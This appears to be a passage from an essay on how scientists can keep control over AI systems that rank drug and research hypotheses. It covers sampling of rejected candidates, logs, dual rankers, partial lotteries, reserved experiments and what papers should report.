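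HALO, the system that Jeon and colleagues built, is the closest thing to a test of this design. It helps chemists modify a molecule to improve four properties that can conflict, such as absorption and liver toxicity. The software groups the variants by which properties got better or worse, explains what the molecules in a group have in common and suggests ways to combine their strengths. Ten medicinal chemists each spent 30 minutes with HALO and 30 minutes with a version that used the same AI model but lacked these features. They submitted seven molecules each time.

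Molecules submitted with HALO improved an average of 3.16 of the four properties, compared with 2.25 without it. They were also more varied, with average structural similarity falling from 58% to 46%.

These results are encouraging, but the quality scores came from the same prediction software that HALO uses, so the chemists could have been learning how to get high scores from that software. Testing all 140 submissions in a laboratory would have cost about \$350,000, at roughly \$2,500 per compound. The experiment also tested grouping, explanations and suggested combinations together, so it doesn't show how much the grouping contributed. The results may not apply to the oncologists, who were choosing from a finished list rather than designing molecules.

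Somebody also has to decide what makes two candidates similar. Grouping drugs by chemical structure might put five treatments for the same disease mechanism into five clusters, and the scientist would still have no choice of mechanism. Clustering by mechanism would be more useful for a system like Robin, which settled on one mechanism before proposing any drugs.

### Mixing in some of the rejects

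A scientist can check what the ranker is discarding by reading a random sample of the rejected hypotheses. The system could shuffle 30 of them with the 30 on the short list and hide all ranks and scores, because people tend to defer to an AI's recommendation when they can see it. The scientist then marks the ones she thinks are worth testing.

If a share $q$ of the rejects is worth testing, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

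$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 10\%$ and $n = 30$, that is about 96%, for three hours of extra reading.

| Rejects worth testing | Chance of at least one in a sample of 30 | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Reading time for that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 | 1.4 hours |
| 10% | 96% | 29 | 2.9 hours |
| 5% | 79% | 59 | 5.9 hours |
| 1% | 26% | 299 | 30 hours |

If she finds no good candidates among 30 rejects, the ranker probably isn't discarding them at a high rate, but it could still be discarding many in total. If leukaemia had an average share of the scored pairs, about 1,170 of its candidates never reached the oncologists. If one per cent of those were good, the ranker would have discarded about 12 good drugs, more than twice as many as the team tested in its first run.

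She can also use the sample to estimate the weighted count of selection. Suppose she marks 12 of the 30 short-listed drugs and 3 of the 30 sampled rejects as worth testing. At that rate, about 117 of all 1,170 rejects would be worth testing, so the short list kept 12 of about 129 drugs worth testing. If her favourite is equally likely to be any of those 129, the pipeline performed about 3.4 bits of selection against her wishes, compared with 5.3 on the plain count. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from about 1.6 to 4.7 bits.

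There is some reason to expect good hypotheses among those rejected, since the ranker in Si and colleagues' 2024 study left out most of the researcher's favourite ideas.

The test fails if she can tell which candidates are rejects. Co-Scientist rewrites its winners several times, so they may read better than a hypothesis that lost early, and a candidate that failed the quick first review won't have a full review. Showing every candidate as a summary of the same length would help. The sample should leave out anything a safety check removed. Her marks are only opinions, so the laboratory should test one or two of the rejects she liked.

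### Keeping a log that people can search

A sample shows roughly how much the pipeline discards, but a scientist who wonders what happened to a particular drug needs a log. The log should record the stage that removed each rejected candidate, the candidate's scores and the stated reason. Storing this costs almost nothing, and Robin already saves most of it. DeBardeleben recommends that automated laboratories keep records of rejected proposals as well as failed experiments, because negative results help later systems avoid repeating work.

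A log of the verdicts gives a scientist real control only if she can return a rejected candidate to the ranking, which none of Co-Scientist's five listed forms of participation allows. Even then, people mostly search for things they already have in mind, so she won't find a good idea there that she would never have thought of. The rationale that a language model writes for each verdict may also mislead her, because it may not describe what determined the verdict.

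### Using two rankers, or one with adjustable weights

Two rankers can direct the scientist's attention to the candidates where her judgment might matter most, which are those that only one ranker lists. If each ranker lists 30 candidates and 20 are on both lists, she has 40 to read, which takes four hours. The display should mark the 20 that are on only one list.

Some of the disagreement between the rankers will be random, so the developers should first rerun each one to see how much its own list changes. The bigger weakness is that she still doesn't see the candidates that both rankers reject. DeBardeleben hypothesizes that using several models could keep competing lines of research alive, especially if the models start from different assumptions or methods. A second ranker that puts novelty first would probably be more useful than another company's model with the same prompt.

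Adjustable weights let a researcher change how the hypotheses are ranked. She might raise the weight on novelty from 20% to 50% and see the new list immediately. Co-Scientist's tournament can't do this as it stands, because each match produces one winner across all the criteria. The judge would have to compare each pair on every criterion separately. With three criteria, Robin's 300 matches would become 900, but changing the weights afterward would require no more matches.

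Interviewed for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the Google economist Mihai Codreanu was optimistic about AI systems that score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. According to the article, the hard part is deciding what to optimise. One hypothesis may be easy to test but add little, while another is expensive and uncertain but could be worth far more.

Adjustable weights let the scientist decide how much each criterion counts, but she could keep changing them until her favourite hypothesis came first. She is free to choose her favourite, but the ranking would then look like independent support for it. She could avoid this by setting the weights before she sees any candidates and recording later changes. It would also help to show how far each weight can move before the top-ranked candidate changes, so that she knows when the exact number doesn't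 matter.

### Reviewing the winners before the system builds on them

All these changes apply to existing candidates. In Co-Scientist, the tournament's winners also become the starting point for new candidates, so a scientist who waits for the final list can't choose ideas that the system never wrote.

She could instead approve the parents of each new set, which would mean spending half an hour per round reading the top five. In the earlier model of a judge that slightly preferred cautious hypotheses, only 4 of the 100 hypotheses in the fourth set were bold. If she required at least two of the five parents to be bold, every later set would contain at least 40 bold hypotheses.

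The main drawback is delay. A ten-round run would take five hours of her time, and it would stop ten times until she was free. Reviewing only the first round or two would give her much of the benefit, since the largest drop in the model came immediately. Frequent reviews can also become a formality. DeBardeleben cites Mitchell and colleagues' argument that a fast, dense stream of decisions can overload the people overseeing AI agents until they approve things routinely.

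Evidence on how well this works is thin. The materials science project that used an extension of Co-Scientist had 25 rounds of human feedback, but apparently no comparison run without the feedback. In the HALO study, chemists pressed a button whenever they had an insight. They used AI to generate molecules an average of 9.1 times before the first insight and 1.4 times after it, while their manual edits rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4.1. One chemist felt that asking the AI for new molecules at that point would mean starting over. Some of the drop may reflect how much of the half-hour was left, but it suggests that scientists want more control once they have their own idea.

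### Drawing lots among near-equals

Research funders have faced a similar problem with proposals that reviewers can't tell apart, and some now use partial lotteries. Reviewers first remove the weak proposals, sometimes fund the best ones outright, and leave the rest to a random draw. In one of the first such lotteries, in 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. Its jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the draw.

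The argument for lotteries is that rankings can separate strong proposals from weak ones but are least reliable near the cut-off, where they are little help in choosing between, say, the 30th proposal and the 31st. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence. One Australian analysis estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if other reviewers had scored them. In the United States, extra money once allowed the national heart institute to fund 165 projects that its ranking would normally have excluded. Those projects earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 projects that had made the cut.

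That probably applies to the leukaemia list too, where the order of many drugs seems to have depended on differences of less than 0.01 in a gene score. The oncologists could have marked every drug they considered worth testing and drawn five at random. A draw lets them spend their time deciding which drugs are good enough and stops meaningless differences in rank from determining which ones get tested, though it doesn't give them more control over the final selection.

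A random draw would also make laboratories less alike. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) warns that scientific methods become less diverse when many groups query the same models. Two laboratories that each test the top five drugs from the same list of 30 will test the same five. If each draws five at random, they will have about 0.8 drugs in common on average.

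So far, evidence from funders is mostly about who receives money. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) covers a scheme in which about 60% of applications pass a quality check and enter the draw. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17% after the lottery began. Their share of applications rose almost as much, from 13% to 19%, so most of the increase probably came from a change in who applied. Applications also grew by about 70%, which must have used up some of the time the lottery saved. The Academy doesn't yet have enough data on the research itself.

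The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes a programme that added a lottery after the quality check. Novelty then became more strongly associated with funding success, and the funded researchers' citations and similar measures varied more. Greater variation suits a laboratory looking for a rare breakthrough better than one that needs most of its tests to succeed.

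A badly designed lottery can be as arbitrary as a ranking. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if every proposal above a threshold has the same chance, a clearly weaker one can win while a stronger one loses. A proposal's chance of selection can also change abruptly at the cutoffs. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found in real review data that changing one review by one point could change that chance by more than 0.3.

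They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score. If candidate $i$ has score $u_i$ and there are $k$ places, its chance is

$$p_i = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; w\,u_i + b\right)\right)$$

where $w$ sets how much the score matters and $b$ takes whatever value makes the chances add up to $k$. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A large $w$ reproduces the ordinary ranking, and a $w$ near zero gives every candidate almost the same chance.

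### Reserving some experiments for doubts

Several candidates can rest on the same mistaken assumption, and drawing lots among them won't reveal it. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations reduce them to 40, people choose six to make, and only two fit the instrument schedule. If the simulations handle heat wrongly, all 40 may be bad choices, so he wants some capacity reserved for testing such assumptions.

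Suppose a laboratory has 20 tests left, all of which depend on one assumption. Checking the assumption first uses up one test. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, the check saves the other 19 tests one time in ten, or 1.9 on average. The check is worth doing if that chance is more than about 5%, provided the check is decisive and the laboratory has a better use for the tests it saves. With only two tests left, the chance would have to be about 50%.

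People may try to get their favourite projects into the reserved places by calling them challenging. DeBardeleben's rule for facility requests would help prevent this. Each request should state which uncertainty the experiment addresses and how either result would change the programme. An experiment doesn't qualify if neither result would change anything. Scientists will probably have to suggest many of these tests themselves, because language models seldom generate hypotheses that an effect doesn't exist. DeBardeleben doesn't report a trial of reserved capacity.

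### When more human choice makes the research worse

These designs assume that the scientist's judgment is worth adding, which isn't always true. Some funders have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The idea is that a lone enthusiast may have noticed something that the average score hides.

Wang tested this idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, comparing ways to choose which ones to accept if the conference had taken 10% more papers each year. Papers with the highest average review scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random. Papers with one unusually strong supporter, after adjusting for the average score, did no better than the random draw. The papers that reviewers disagreed about most didn't do clearly better either.

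If a scientist rescues a hypothesis that the ranker and all her colleagues dislike, she may do no better than by picking a reject at random. Averaging the judgments of several scientists might work better. Similarly, disagreement between two rankers is a reason to read a candidate more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the candidate is good.

Wang's study is limited because citation records could be found for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and because average citations are weak evidence about rare breakthroughs. Reviewers with a real golden ticket might also use knowledge that their scores don't reflect. Other evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues' trained system predicted the results of AI experiments better than a panel of experts, but the researcher in Si and colleagues' study chose ideas that reviewers liked better than the ranker's.

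Scientists are also under pressure to leave more of the choice to software. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that AI saves the scientists surveyed nearly seven hours a week and that there is a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments. The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

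Reading 30 rejected candidates would take three of those seven hours, and many scientists already spend much of the saved time checking AI output. But if experiments are the bottleneck, the extra reading needn't delay anything, since the next laboratory slot may be weeks away. A backlog also makes the choice more important, because most of the hypotheses in it will have to wait. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey didn't measure the hypotheses' quality, so some may not deserve a test. About half the scientists also said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, which is a reason to keep some slots for bolder ideas.

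### When to leave the choice to the ranker

Letting the ranker choose is reasonable when testing a candidate costs less than having a scientist read about it. If a scientist's time costs \$100 an hour, a six-minute review costs \$10. One \$2,500 compound test costs as much as 250 reviews, so it makes sense to read carefully before testing a drug. If the test is a computer program that runs for a few cents, she should usually just run it. The test must also give a decisive result, as a proof checker does when it accepts or rejects a proof.

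It also matters whether researchers can recover from a bad choice. A failed test on a common cell line wastes some money, but the team can try another drug the next week. A rare patient sample can't be replaced once it is used up, and a brief astronomical event can't be observed later if the telescope was pointed elsewhere. Jimenez and colleagues recommend explicit limits on what AI agents that can start physical experiments may do without approval, along with human checkpoints and an audit trail.

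A scientist can also leave the choice to the ranker if she endorses its criterion and has checked that the ranker applies it. If she has read 30 rejected hypotheses and wanted none of them, she has a decent reason to accept the top five for similar goals. She should repeat the check when the developers change the model or the prompt, since her evidence is about the old version. DeBardeleben adds that a named person or body must take responsibility for consequential actions, even if nobody selected each intermediate step.

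### What a paper should report

Readers can judge these matters for themselves if the paper gives them enough information. A paper about a pipeline of this kind should include:

- the research goal, the criteria and any weights, exactly as the judge received them, and who wrote each part;
- the number of candidates entering and leaving each stage after merging duplicates, with the rule and who or what applied it;
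- any points during the run when people gave feedback, added candidates or approved the parents of new ones;
- the length of the short list, and whether the selectors could see ranks or scores;
- the number of selectors, the hours they spent, and the rank of each candidate they chose, with a sentence on why they passed over any higher-ranked ones;
- how many short-listed candidates stayed on the list when the ranker ran again on the same field;
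- how many rejected candidates people read without labels, and how many of those they thought worth testing;
- every laboratory result, including failures and any tests of candidates from outside the short list;
- the model versions, and where readers can find the prompts and the log of rejected candidates.
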